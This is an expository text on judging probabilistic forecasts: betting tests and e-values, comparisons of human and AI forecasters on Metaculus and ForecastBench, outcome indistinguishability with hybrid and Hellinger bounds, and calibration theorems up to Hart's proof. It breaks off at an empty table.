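A judge can avoid this problem by imagining a sceptic who bets against the forecaster. The sceptic starts with a capital of 1. When the forecaster announces a probability p of rain, a bet on rain returns 1/p times the stake if it rains, and a bet on a dry day returns 1/(1 − p) times the stake if it doesn't. These odds are fair if p is right. A sceptic who thinks that the probability is really q puts a fraction q of the capital on rain and the rest on a dry day. Rain then multiplies the capital by q/p, and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the forecaster is right, the expected multiplier is

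$$p \cdot \frac{q}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-p} = q + (1-q) = 1.$$

So the sceptic can't expect to make money from correct forecasts, whatever q is and however it depends on earlier days.

Suppose the sceptic stops when the capital reaches 20, or after N days if it hasn't by then. Because every bet was fair, the expected final capital is still 1. The capital can't be negative, so this expectation is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20, and that probability is therefore at most 1/20. This holds for every N, so the chance of *ever* reaching 20 against a correct forecaster is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. It lets the judge look every day and reject the forecaster as soon as the capital reaches 20, even if the sceptic would have lost it all later.

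For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain every day and a sceptic believes the chance is 40%. The sceptic's capital doubles on each wet day and is multiplied by 0.75 on each dry day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | wet | dry | dry | wet | wet | dry | wet | wet | wet |
| Capital | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3.38 | 6.75 | 13.5 | 27 |

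The judge rejects the forecaster on day 9, but this was an unusually wet spell. If it really rained on 40% of days, the capital would typically take about a month to reach 20, and if the forecaster was right, the capital would tend to shrink. In the hundred-day record, a sceptic who knew the final frequencies in advance and bet on 25% and 65% throughout would have finished with a capital of only 1.96.

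Statisticians call the sceptic's capital an e-value. More generally, an e-value is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The sceptic has to choose bets before seeing the outcomes, and someone who looks for the wrong fault loses money even against a bad forecaster. Low capital is therefore weak evidence of calibration. A judge can hedge by dividing the initial capital among several sceptics with different suspicions, since an average of e-values is also an e-value. With ten sceptics, one of them has to multiply its share by 200 if the others lose everything. (A forecaster who knows the sceptic's strategy can also choose forecasts that keep the capital from growing, which is the idea behind defensive forecasting.)

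### What the bets found at German weather stations

For each forecast distribution, Arnold and colleagues calculated the probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, just as a rank histogram is flat. Their sceptic uses past days to estimate where the probabilities cluster and bets that the next one will fall there too.

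In simulations with 360 forecasts, betting tests that could stop early detected faults about as often as standard tests of a fixed-length record. A standard test was better at detecting bias, while the betting tests were better at detecting forecasts with too much or too little spread. A judge who used only the final betting capital, and not its earlier peaks, detected fewer faults than the standard tests did.

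They then tested statistically corrected forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German stations, with over 1,850 days per station between 2009 and March 2014. One-day wind forecasts for Schwerin had a nearly flat histogram over the whole period. The sceptic's capital was over ten million at the end of 2011 but close to zero at the end of the test. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction around the end of 2011, so the opposite biases cancelled out in the histogram and the sceptic lost money on bets that had worked before. If the forecasts were calibrated, the capital would have at most a one in ten million chance of reaching ten million. This is strong evidence against calibration even after the threshold is raised from 20 to 3,960 to allow for the 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time.

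The capital from betting against one-day temperature forecasts for the island of Heligoland grew in the first half of most years and stalled in the second. The forecasts were biased only from January to June. The forecasters had fitted separate corrections for April to September and October to March, periods that didn't match the bias.

### Deciding which of two forecasters is better

A difference between two Brier scores can also come from luck. Suppose one forecaster gives a baseball team a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 55%. The first forecaster's score is better by 0.04 if the team wins and worse by 0.06 if it loses. If the more skilled forecaster's true advantage averages 0.0016 per game, detecting it takes thousands of games.

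That is about the size of the difference that Choe and Ramdas found between two real forecasters. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds for 25,165 Major League Baseball games between 2010 and 2019. Their method produces a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each game. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to that game. The method relies on the same betting argument and doesn't require the games to be independent or the forecasters' relative skill to stay constant. The betting odds were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game, and the evidence became clear only after about 10,000 games. Because baseball is hard to predict, the odds beat even a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.009, which left little room for a difference between the two forecasters.

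An average can hide changes over time. In a second study, Choe and Ramdas compared three ways of correcting one-day rain forecasts at four European airports, using 1,128 to 1,809 days of data from each. In Brussels, one method looked better than another by 2012, had no clear lead from late that year until late 2015, and regained it in 2016. In several other comparisons, the data never showed a clear difference between the methods.

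Tests also differ in the hypothesis they reject. Henzi and Ziegel had earlier tested the same rain forecasts with bets against the hypothesis that one method is never better than another on any day. That hypothesis is false even if the method is slightly better on Sundays and much worse the rest of the week. In Frankfurt, there was strong evidence that one method had sometimes beaten a rival, but not that it had done so on average. The average is usually more relevant to someone choosing a forecast to use every day.

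### A hundred questions that turn on one event

The betting test works even when one day's outcome depends on earlier ones, because the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. It is harder to apply to questions that are open at the same time. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 70% chance in each of a hundred seats, and a national swing decides them all the same way. Even if 70% is right, there is a 30% chance that the party wins none. A judge who treated the seats as independent would put this result 15 standard deviations below the expected 70 wins.

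Weaker links between questions also make their outcomes much less informative. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of ρ, the average outcome is only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred questions are as informative as about 17 independent ones. With 0.2 the equivalent is about 5, and adding more questions of the same kind never raises it above 5. The judge can't multiply the sceptic's winnings from such questions together, because the bets aren't made one after another. Averaging the winnings is always valid, but if all the questions depend on one event, a hundred bets then give no more evidence than one.

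Forecasts for several days ahead overlap in a similar way, because the forecaster makes the next few before learning how the first turned out. One solution is to divide the record into interleaved sequences, bet on each separately and average the capital. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives the threshold for a 5% test of forecasts k days ahead as e ln(k)/0.05, where e is about 2.718. For three days ahead, the sceptic needs a capital of about 60 instead of 20.

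Consistency bars have the same weakness, and Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that theirs assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. Sometimes a forecaster's error is too large for dependence between cases to explain. The Weather Channel's forecasts were for places that often shared the same weather, but even if its 4,930 forecasts of 20% provided only as much information as 500 independent ones, the shortfall would still be about eight standard deviations.

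### How many questions a ranking needs

Comparisons between people and AI systems usually have far fewer outcomes than the baseball study. In the spring of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with one of ten AI bots on 99 questions in its FutureEval tournament. If an event happened, the bots' score on that question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

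The width of the interval implies that scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If the true gap was 1.25 points, an interval based on about 800 independent questions would have an even chance of excluding zero, and an 80% chance would take about 1,650. That number had risen nearly fiftyfold in a year as the bots caught up. A year earlier, when they trailed by 20 points over 93 questions, about 35 questions would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, even though scores varied more then, with a standard deviation of about 42.

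The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, which is more than two and a half standard deviations above 50% if the questions were independent. Counting wins would have put them clearly ahead. But when the bots won, they often did so by larger margins, which a count of wins leaves out. A forecaster who gains a little on most questions and occasionally makes a disastrous forecast would therefore do well on such a count.

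Rankings of individuals are even less certain. The top ten of the 173 bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points in their own tournament, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so none was clearly the best. The more competitors there are, the more likely the leader was also lucky. Metaculus therefore chose the bot team by its results on other questions, so that luck in qualifying wouldn't count again in the comparison with the professionals. It also gave some of those questions less weight because their outcomes might be correlated.

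The next season was even closer, with the professionals leading by 0.26 points and a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a true lead of several points for either side. Metaculus would need more than 500 times as many questions to have a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.26 points.

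ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who have outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, it reported that several systems had probably reached parity with them. The p-value for a difference between the leading system and the superforecasters was 0.41. A high p-value alone can't establish parity, because a small or noisy sample could also produce one. ForecastBench last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Scoring only the AI systems on more questions can't remove the uncertainty this adds. ForecastBench planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

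## What a guarantee for one sample implies for many independent samples

A judge needs a long record to count wet days, compare scores or bet against a forecaster. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) instead gives a guarantee about a single case with a single outcome. An argument from cryptography extends this guarantee to anyone who sees many independent cases, but it weakens as the number of cases grows.

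### One case, real or simulated

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes OI as a comparison of two worlds. In both, a patient x comes at random from the same population. In the natural world, y is the patient's real outcome, say 1 for surviving five years and 0 otherwise. In the simulated world, a computer replaces y with a random outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x), the predictor's forecast for that patient.

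A distinguisher is a procedure that receives the patient's file and one of the two outcomes, and outputs 0 or 1. A predictor satisfies OI with error ε, for a chosen class of distinguishers, if every distinguisher A in the class has

$$\left|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. For example, a distinguisher might output 1 for smokers who survived. If 9% of all patients are smokers who survived, but the simulation produces 12%, the advantage is 0.03. The advantage is an average over the whole population, so nobody can measure it from one patient. It depends only on the difference between the two rates, so an output of 1 doesn't mean that the forecast was good or bad.

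How strict OI is depends on the class of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the class contains a distinguisher like this one for every possible set of patients, only a predictor close to Nature's probabilities can satisfy OI with a small error. They therefore concentrate on efficient distinguishers, usually measuring efficiency by circuit size, the number of elementary logical operations a procedure needs.

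With this restriction, a predictor can satisfy OI and still be far from the truth. Suppose Nature is deterministic, with half the patients certain to survive and half certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is off by 50 percentage points for each of them, yet no efficient distinguisher has more than a tiny advantage.

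### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues illustrate their versions of OI with a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The versions differ in what the board may see:

- **No access:** the board sees the patient's file and the real or simulated outcome.
- **Sample access:** it also sees the program's forecast for that patient.
- **Oracle access:** it can also run the program on other patients, for example to see how the forecast changes with age.
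- **Code access:** it can read the program itself.

A predictor that satisfies OI exists at every level, however complicated Nature is. An algorithm can build one by starting with a forecast of 50% for everyone and searching for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε. If it finds one, it shifts the forecasts in the direction the distinguisher's outputs indicate, then searches again. Each correction reduces the mean squared distance from Nature's probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance is at most 1/4 at the start, so the algorithm stops after at most 1/(3ε²) corrections.

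The finished predictor contains the distinguishers used to correct it. With no access or sample access, its size is at most proportional to s/ε², where s is the size of the distinguishers. With oracle access, each distinguisher may run the current predictor q times, so each correction can multiply the predictor's size by about q. The bound is then s multiplied by a power of q, with an exponent of order 1/ε². If counting fully connected groups of points in a network is as hard as commonly assumed, some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a program, because past predictions alone allow only weaker checks.

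### Why sample access amounts to multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on each of many chosen groups at once, for example among smokers, among women and among patients over 70. To see the connection with OI, take one group and one forecast value v. Let a distinguisher output 1 if the patient is in the group, the forecast is v and the outcome is 1. In the simulated world, a fraction v of the patients in the group with forecast v have outcome 1. In the natural world, the fraction is whatever really happened. The advantage is therefore

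$$\text{share of patients in the group with forecast } v \;\times\; |\text{observed frequency} - v|.$$

If smokers with a 30% survival forecast make up 2% of all patients, and 45% of them survive, the advantage is 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.003. A serious calibration fault that affects few patients can give a distinguisher only a small advantage.

Multicalibration also implies sample-access OI. For each forecast value and each outcome, any deterministic distinguisher outputs 1 on some set of patients. If the predictor is calibrated on all of these sets, the distinguisher outputs 1 about equally often in both worlds. Sample-access OI and multicalibration are therefore equivalent when all cases come from one fixed distribution, although converting one guarantee into the other changes the size of the error. Dwork and colleagues show that a multicalibration error of ε/4 is enough for an OI error of ε.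 In the other direction, if there are ten forecast values and the smallest group contains 5% of patients, their theorem requires an OI error of 0.00005 to guarantee calibration to within 0.1, and the guarantee excludes forecast values that are very rare within a group.

With no access, the board can check only multiaccuracy, which requires the average forecast in each group to be right. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, but a program arbitrarily forecasts 0% or 100% for each one. Its averages are about right in every simple group. A board that sees the forecasts can output 1 whenever a patient with a forecast of 100% has died, which happens in a quarter of real cases and never in the simulation.

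### The hybrid argument

Now suppose the board receives m patients, drawn independently, whose outcomes are either all real or all simulated. Dwork and colleagues define m-sample OI by the same inequality, with a distinguisher $A_m$ that takes the whole list:

$$\left|\Pr[A_m((x_1,y_1),\ldots,(x_m,y_m))=1]-\Pr[A_m((x_1,\tilde y_1),\ldots,(x_m,\tilde y_m))=1]\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

If no one-sample distinguisher has an advantage above ε/m, then no m-sample distinguisher of the same size has an advantage above ε. The proof uses a hybrid argument, a method that goes back to the cryptographers Goldwasser and Micali, to turn any successful m-sample distinguisher into a successful one-sample distinguisher.

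1. Suppose that some $A_m$ has an advantage greater than ε.
2. Let $H_j$ be a list in which the first j patients have simulated outcomes and the rest have real ones. $H_0$ is then entirely real and $H_m$ entirely simulated, and $H_{j-1}$ differs from $H_j$ only in the outcome of patient j.
3. Let $a_j$ be the probability that $A_m$ outputs 1 on $H_j$. The total difference is a sum of m steps:
$$a_0-a_m=(a_0-a_1)+(a_1-a_2)+\cdots+(a_{m-1}-a_m).$$
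The sum is greater than ε in size, so the average step is greater than ε/m.
4. Build a one-sample distinguisher as follows. Choose j at random from 1 to m. Put the case to be judged in place j, fill the earlier places with simulated cases and the later places with real ones, and run $A_m$ on the list.
5. If the case is real, the list is an example of $H_{j-1}$. If it is simulated, the list is an example of $H_j$. The new distinguisher's advantage is therefore the average step, which is greater than ε/m. This contradicts the one-sample guarantee.

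With three patients, for example, $A_3$ might output 1 on 62% of entirely real lists, 58% of lists with one simulated outcome, 50% of lists with two, and 47% of entirely simulated lists. The total drop is 15 percentage points, in steps of 4, 8 and 3. A one-sample distinguisher that chooses the place at random has an advantage of 0.05, and one that always uses the second place has an advantage of 0.08.

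Because of the factor m, the theorem requires a one-sample error of 0.001 to keep the advantage below 0.1 for lists of a hundred patients. The limit on the number of corrections then rises from 33 to more than 330,000.

### What the one-sample distinguisher must be able to do

Step 4 requires other cases. The distinguisher can fill the later places with real cases from stored records, and the earlier places with outcomes it simulates by querying the predictor about other patients. This is why Dwork and colleagues state the theorem for oracle access with stored samples.

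Without oracle access, the designer of the distinguisher can write the other cases into it in advance, including their forecasts if $A_m$ uses them. Some fixed choice of place and cases does at least as well as the random choice does on average, so the designer can use that one. This works for circuits because a circuit can contain any fixed data that fits within its size limit. It doesn't automatically work for an ordinary program that has to find the data itself.

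The theorem can fail if distinguishers have no such supply. Suppose that all patients at one hospital survive and all patients at another, equally large hospital die, while the predictor says 50% for everyone. Distinguishers can check whether two patients come from the same hospital, but can't store anything about either hospital. With one patient, their only useful information is the outcome, which is 1 half the time whether it is real or simulated, so their advantage is zero. With two patients, they can output 1 if the hospital is the same and the outcomes differ. This never happens with real outcomes but happens a quarter of the time with simulated ones, so their advantage is 1/4. A distinguisher that stores one survivor's record can get the same advantage with only one new patient, by outputting 1 if that patient is from the same hospital and has died.

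The proof also relies on independence. Because the cases don't affect each other, the distinguisher can fill the other places without knowing anything about the case being judged. In a sequence where today's outcome changes tomorrow's probabilities, the distinguisher would have to continue the sequence realistically from whatever case it received.

### When the same patient appears twice

The predictor that assigns everyone a probability of 50% seems to contradict the theorem. No efficient distinguisher can tell its simulated outcomes from real ones given one case, because Nature's deterministic outcomes look random. But if the board receives two outcomes for the same patient, the real ones always agree and the simulated ones agree only half the time, as with the doctors' labels for clear and ambiguous scans. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when the two outcomes disagree has an advantage of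 1/2.

The theorem doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that each patient in the list is drawn independently from the population. In a population of a million, two draws pick the same patient with probability one in a million, so the same distinguisher has an advantage of only one in two million. But longer lists contain more pairs, so repeats become common even when the list is much shorter than the population.

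| Patients in the list | Expected pairs of entries for the same patient | Chance that a simulated list contains a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.00005% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 12.5 | 99.8% |

A real list never contains a contradiction, so the last column is also the distinguisher's advantage. At 1,000 patients the advantage is 0.22, so by the theorem some one-sample distinguisher must have an advantage of at least 0.00022. One such distinguisher stores the real outcomes of 999 patients and outputs 1 whenever the new case pairs one of those patients with the wrong outcome. Its advantage is 999 divided by two million, or about 0.0005. Storing more outcomes would increase this advantage, so the 50% forecast is indistinguishable from the real outcomes only if the distinguisher's memory is limited.

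This memory is almost useless in a much larger population. If patients' files are equally likely to be any string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible patients, and the probability that even a list of a billion would include the same patient with two different outcomes is only about 2 in 10¹³. A judge could draw new patients for years and gain almost no evidence against the 50% forecast, while a second outcome for one patient would help immediately. Repeated labels, such as the k-snapshots of Ahdritz and colleagues, provide such second outcomes, but they can't be collected for outcomes like survival that occur only once.

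### A slightly biased coin

The theorem allows the advantage to grow in proportion to the number of cases, but the actual advantage often grows much more slowly. If a predictor says 50% for every toss of a coin that comes up heads 51% of the time, the best advantage from one toss is 0.01. The linear bound for m tosses is m × 0.01, which permits an advantage of 0.5 after 50 tosses. The one-sample advantage is also 0.01 for a predictor that says an event is impossible when its real probability is 1%.

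| Cases | Linear bound | 50% forecast, 51% in reality | 0% forecast, 1% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | more than 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.68 | almost 1 |

Reaching an advantage of 0.5 against the forecast of 0% takes about 69 cases, because a single occurrence of the event refutes that forecast. For the coin, it takes about 4,500 tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the expected numbers of heads are 5,000 and 5,100, which are two standard deviations apart. In general, detecting a small bias of b in a nearly fair coin takes on the order of 1/b² tosses, whereas the linear bound rules out detection only up to the order of 1/b tosses.

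The one-sample advantage can't distinguish these two examples, but the Hellinger distance can. For two distributions P and Q, its square is

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2.$$

The square roots give more weight to differences near zero. Raising the probability of a supposedly impossible event from 0 to 0.01 changes its square root by 0.1, but raising a coin's probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the square root by only about 0.007. The squared distance is about 0.005 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second.

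Expanding the square gives $1-d_H^2=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. For independent samples, the probabilities multiply, so this sum does too, and m samples turn $1-d_H^2$ into $(1-d_H^2)^m$. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, use this to bound the best possible advantage from both sides:

$$1-e^{-m\,d_H^2}\;\le\;\text{best advantage from } m \text{ samples}\;\le\;\sqrt{2m\,d_H^2}.$$

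The number of samples needed for a substantial advantage is therefore $1/d_H^2$, up to a constant factor. For an advantage of 0.5 against the coin, the bounds put the number of tosses between 2,500 and about 13,900, and the true number is 4,500.

The same calculation applies to the smokers with a 30% forecast and a 45% survival rate. They make up so little of the population that the one-sample advantage is 0.003. The linear bound allows an advantage of 0.5 after 167 patients, but reaching it takes about 900, of whom about 18 would be smokers with that forecast.

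### Bounds for efficient distinguishers

The Hellinger bounds apply to the best possible distinguisher, even if no computer could run it. If Nature is deterministic and the forecast is 50% for every patient, a distinguisher that knew every patient's outcome could check whether all m outcomes were right. Simulated outcomes pass this check with probability 1/2ᵐ, so with ten patients this distinguisher would have an advantage of 99.9%, while an efficient one would still have almost no advantage.

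Cryptographers met this problem before OI existed. In 2008 Halevi and Rabin, in *Degradation and Amplification of Computational Hardness*, studied defective commitment schemes. A commitment scheme is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, in which a sender fixes a bit without revealing it. Suppose that a defect gives the receiver an advantage of 2/3 in guessing the bit, which means guessing correctly five times out of six. If the sender commits to the same bit twice, the hybrid argument limits the advantage only to 4/3, which is no limit at all. Halevi and Rabin proved that after t repetitions an efficient receiver's advantage is at most

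$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^t,$$

plus a negligible amount. This gives 8/9 for two repetitions, so the scheme still hides something.

Geier, in *A Tight Computational Indistinguishability Bound of Product Distributions*, proved the corresponding bound for m independent samples with a smaller loss in circuit size. If the one-sample advantage is at most 0.5, the three-sample advantage is at most 0.875 plus an error that can be as small as desired, while the linear bound gives 1.5. The m-sample guarantee covers only smaller distinguishers than the one-sample guarantee does. For a one-sample advantage of 0.01, 50 samples and an added error of one in a million, they can be about a twentieth of the original size, minus an allowance for the stored samples.

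For two samples, Geier's proof starts with a trivial distinguisher that always outputs 1 and improves it repeatedly, because filling in the other sample at random is not enough. In each round, the current guess about the first sample determines which distribution its partner is drawn from. The two-sample distinguisher is then run on the pair, and its output becomes the next guess. Each round makes the circuit larger, which accounts for the loss in size. Geier also proved a version for ordinary programs, but it assumes that both distributions can be sampled efficiently.

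Geier calls the bound tight because some pairs of distributions reach it, such as a forecast of 0% for an event with a probability of 1%. The coin does not reach it, and the improvement there is slight. The new bound permits an advantage of 0.5 after 69 tosses instead of 50.

### Counting samples with a pseudo-Hellinger distance

Marcussen and colleagues found a bound that adapts to each pair of distributions. They replace both distributions with stand-ins that distinguishers of size s can't tell from the originals with an advantage above ε. The *pseudo-Hellinger distance* δ is the smallest Hellinger distance between any two such stand-ins. When Nature is deterministic but looks random, the simulated cases can stand in for the real ones, so δ is zero. An efficient distinguisher can use all the statistical information in a coin flip, so the coin's δ is close to the ordinary Hellinger distance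 if ε is small enough.

By their theorem, distinguishers of size s that see m samples have an advantage of at most $\sqrt{2m\delta^2}+2m\varepsilon$, and some larger distinguisher has an advantage of at least $1-e^{-m\delta^2}-2m\varepsilon$. So when ε is small enough for the error terms not to matter, about 1/δ² samples are necessary and sufficient for distinguishing.

Multicalibration gives a way to find suitable stand-ins. For OI, the method would start by mixing real and simulated cases in equal numbers and predicting which kind each case is. A multicalibrated predictor sorts the mixture into about 1/ε groups, and small distinguishers can hardly separate the two kinds within each group. The stand-in for the real cases keeps the fraction of real cases that fall in each group, but replaces the cases with random ones from the mixture in that group. The stand-in for the simulated cases is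 built the same way.

The two stand-ins then differ only in how often each group occurs, so the best distinguisher needs only the group of each case. For each case, it divides the group's frequency among simulated cases by its frequency among real ones. It multiplies these ratios over all m cases and outputs 1 if the product is above 1. This works equally well on the original cases, because they fall into the groups at the same rates as their stand-ins.

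The theorem's weakness is the difference in size between the distinguishers in its two parts, because it does not cover distinguishers of sizes in between. The successful distinguisher can be larger than s by a factor of about m/ε⁶, not counting further terms. With 10,000 samples, ε has to be about 1/200,000 to keep the error term 2mε down to 0.1, which makes the factor more than 10³⁵, ignoring constants.

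In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) reduced m/ε⁶ to m/ε², which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ in this example. They showed that the method needs only calibrated multiaccuracy, not full multicalibration. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires the right average in every group, but calibration only over the whole population. Gopalan and colleagues had found that it is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone.

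Dwork and Tankala then removed the difference in size altogether, using predictors they call supersimulators, which even much larger distinguishers cannot tell from the truth. This does not contradict the earlier result that, for any fixed size limit, some target defeats every predictor of that size, because Dwork and Tankala choose the limit after the target. They begin with a forecast of 50% and allow distinguishers much larger than the current predictor. If one succeeds, they use it to correct the predictor, which becomes larger, and raise the limit again. As with OI predictors, each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must stop. Dwork and Tankala note that the code-access construction for OI already contained such predictors, although nobody had pointed this out.

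The distinguisher that multiplies ratios over m samples is roughly m times as large as the predictor it uses. A supersimulator can resist distinguishers of that size, so the upper and lower bounds can refer to the same size limit. But for ten samples and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable limit exists between the chosen starting size and a maximum more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large.

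## Making forecasts that are calibrated on any sequence

The hybrid argument doesn't carry over to a sequence of dependent outcomes, so a judge who wants a guarantee for such a sequence needs another approach. Calibration is a natural candidate because a theorem about it in Dawid's 1982 paper applies to sequences of any kind.

### The forecaster's own certainty

The theorem concerns a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster who starts with a prior, which is a single probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. Each day's forecast is the probability of rain that the prior implies, given everything that has happened so far. These forecasts are coherent, meaning that no combination of bets at the forecaster's odds guarantees that the forecaster loses money.

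Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must assign a probability of 1 to being calibrated in the long run. On the forecaster's own assumptions, the days with a 30% forecast are like flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time, so in the long run it must rain on 30% of them.

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that without such feedback a coherent forecaster doesn't generally expect to be calibrated. For example, someone who gives a party a 70% chance of winning each of a hundred seats, but believes that a single swing will make it win all of them or none, must be certain that these forecasts will be badly calibrated.

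Even with feedback, the probability of 1 is only the forecaster's opinion. Suppose a forecaster initially considers every long-run frequency of rain equally likely, and considers the days independent given that frequency. The forecast is then the number of wet days so far plus one, divided by the number of days so far plus two, which is Laplace's rule of succession. Now suppose the weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with a dry day.

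| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Weather | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet |

It never rains after a forecast of exactly 1/2, and it always rains after a forecast just below 1/2. While this pattern lasts, each day adds at least half a day to the calibration error. But the prior gives endless alternation a probability of zero, and a probability of 1 stays at 1 after any finite record to which the prior gave a positive probability. After ten thousand alternating days, the forecaster is therefore still certain that the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, though most people would have changed the method long before. This helps explain why Dawid's abstract refers to the theorem's "destructive implications for the theory of coherence".

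Oakes (1985) showed that no prior produces calibrated forecasts on every sequence. A broader prior that allowed for alternating weather would fix this example, but its forecasts would still be miscalibrated on some other sequence.

### Rain whenever the forecast is below one half

Dawid gave a different proof of the same result, also in 1985. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, states the counterexample in a simple form that defeats every deterministic method, Bayesian or not. Nature makes it rain if the forecast is below one half, and keeps the day dry otherwise. The proof that this works takes three lines:

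1. After a forecast p below 1/2 it always rains, so each such day adds 1 − p, which is more than 1/2, to the gap at p.
2. After a forecast p of 1/2 or more it never rains, so each such day adds p, which is at least 1/2, to the gap at p.
3. All the days with the same forecast therefore err in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the calibration error after T days is at least T/2.

This Nature produces the alternating weather when the forecaster uses Laplace's rule. A forecaster who says 50% every day does no better, because then it never rains.

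If the judge puts all forecasts below one half in one pool and the rest in another, one of the two pools still has a gap of at least T/4, so the fault doesn't come from counting 0.499 and 0.5 as separate forecasts. Rounding the forecasts to whole percentages doesn't help either, since Nature can apply its rule to the rounded numbers.

A deterministic method computes each forecast from the past, so anyone who knows the method can work out the whole bad sequence before the first day. An oblivious adversary, which fixes the sequence without seeing the forecasts, is therefore enough to make the method fail. The sequence may be very easy for another forecaster to predict, as alternating weather is, but a forecaster using this method will still fail on it.

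### Hiding the draw from Nature

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra accepted in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that Nature can defeat a forecaster who may not randomise, but they proved that one who randomises can keep the expected calibration error growing more slowly than T, whatever Nature does. Their method uses no knowledge of the weather, which raises the question of what a calibrated record shows about expertise. They first reported the result in 1991. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, publication took seven more years because journals kept rejecting the paper on the grounds that its result couldn't be true.

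The order of moves matters a great deal. In Gupta and Ramdas's version, Nature chooses the chance of rain after seeing the forecaster's odds for the day, such as an equal chance of announcing 49% or 50%, but before seeing which number is drawn. If Nature also sees the number drawn, it can apply the rule above to that number, and the error is again at least T/2.

The theorem covers only outcomes that are decided without seeing the current random draw of the forecast. It covers drivers who react to last week's traffic forecasts, but not drivers who read this morning's forecast before choosing a route, or depositors who withdraw their money after reading that their bank will probably fail. A forecaster may still happen to be calibrated in these cases, but no method can guarantee it against every possible reaction.

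Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, use an explanation from Schervish for why a little secret randomness makes so much difference. A malevolent Nature can make one forecaster look bad, but it has trouble making many different forecasters look bad at once. A forecaster who randomises is like many deterministic forecasters, one for each possible sequence of random draws. Nature has to choose a single outcome for all of them, and rain that worsens the record of those who said 49% improves the record of those who said 50% and had seen too little rain on their earlier 50% days.

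### Hart's proof

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a much simpler proof in 1995, at a lecture Foster gave in Jerusalem. It starts with an easier game in which Nature must reveal its strategy in advance. The strategy may be random and may depend on anything in the history, but Forecaster knows it and so can calculate each morning's true chance of rain, $q_t$.

Forecaster rounds $q_t$ to the nearest of $m$ values, the midpoints of $m$ equal intervals between 0 and 1. If it announced $q_t$ exactly, its forecasts might never repeat, and there would be no errors at the same forecast to cancel each other. With rounding, the calibration error has two sources.

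The first is rounding. Each forecast is within 1/(2m) of the true chance, so rounding contributes at most T/(2m) over T days.

The second is noise. Take one forecast value, used on n days, and compare the number of wet days with the sum of the true chances on those days. Each day's difference, $y_t - q_t$, averages zero given the past and has a variance of at most 1/4. Today's weather may affect tomorrow's chance of rain, but $q_t$ already takes that into account, so the differences on separate days are uncorrelated and their variances simply add up. The total variance is at most n/4, which makes the average size of the gap at most √n/2. The sum over all m values is largest if Forecaster uses each of them equally often, on T/m days, and it is then

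$$m \times \tfrac12\sqrt{T/m} = \tfrac12\sqrt{mT}.$$

Together, the two sources give

$$\text{expected calibration error} \;\le\; \frac{T}{2m} + \frac12\sqrt{mT}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the days over more values, so that less of the noise cancels. For a million days:

| Values m | Rounding | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
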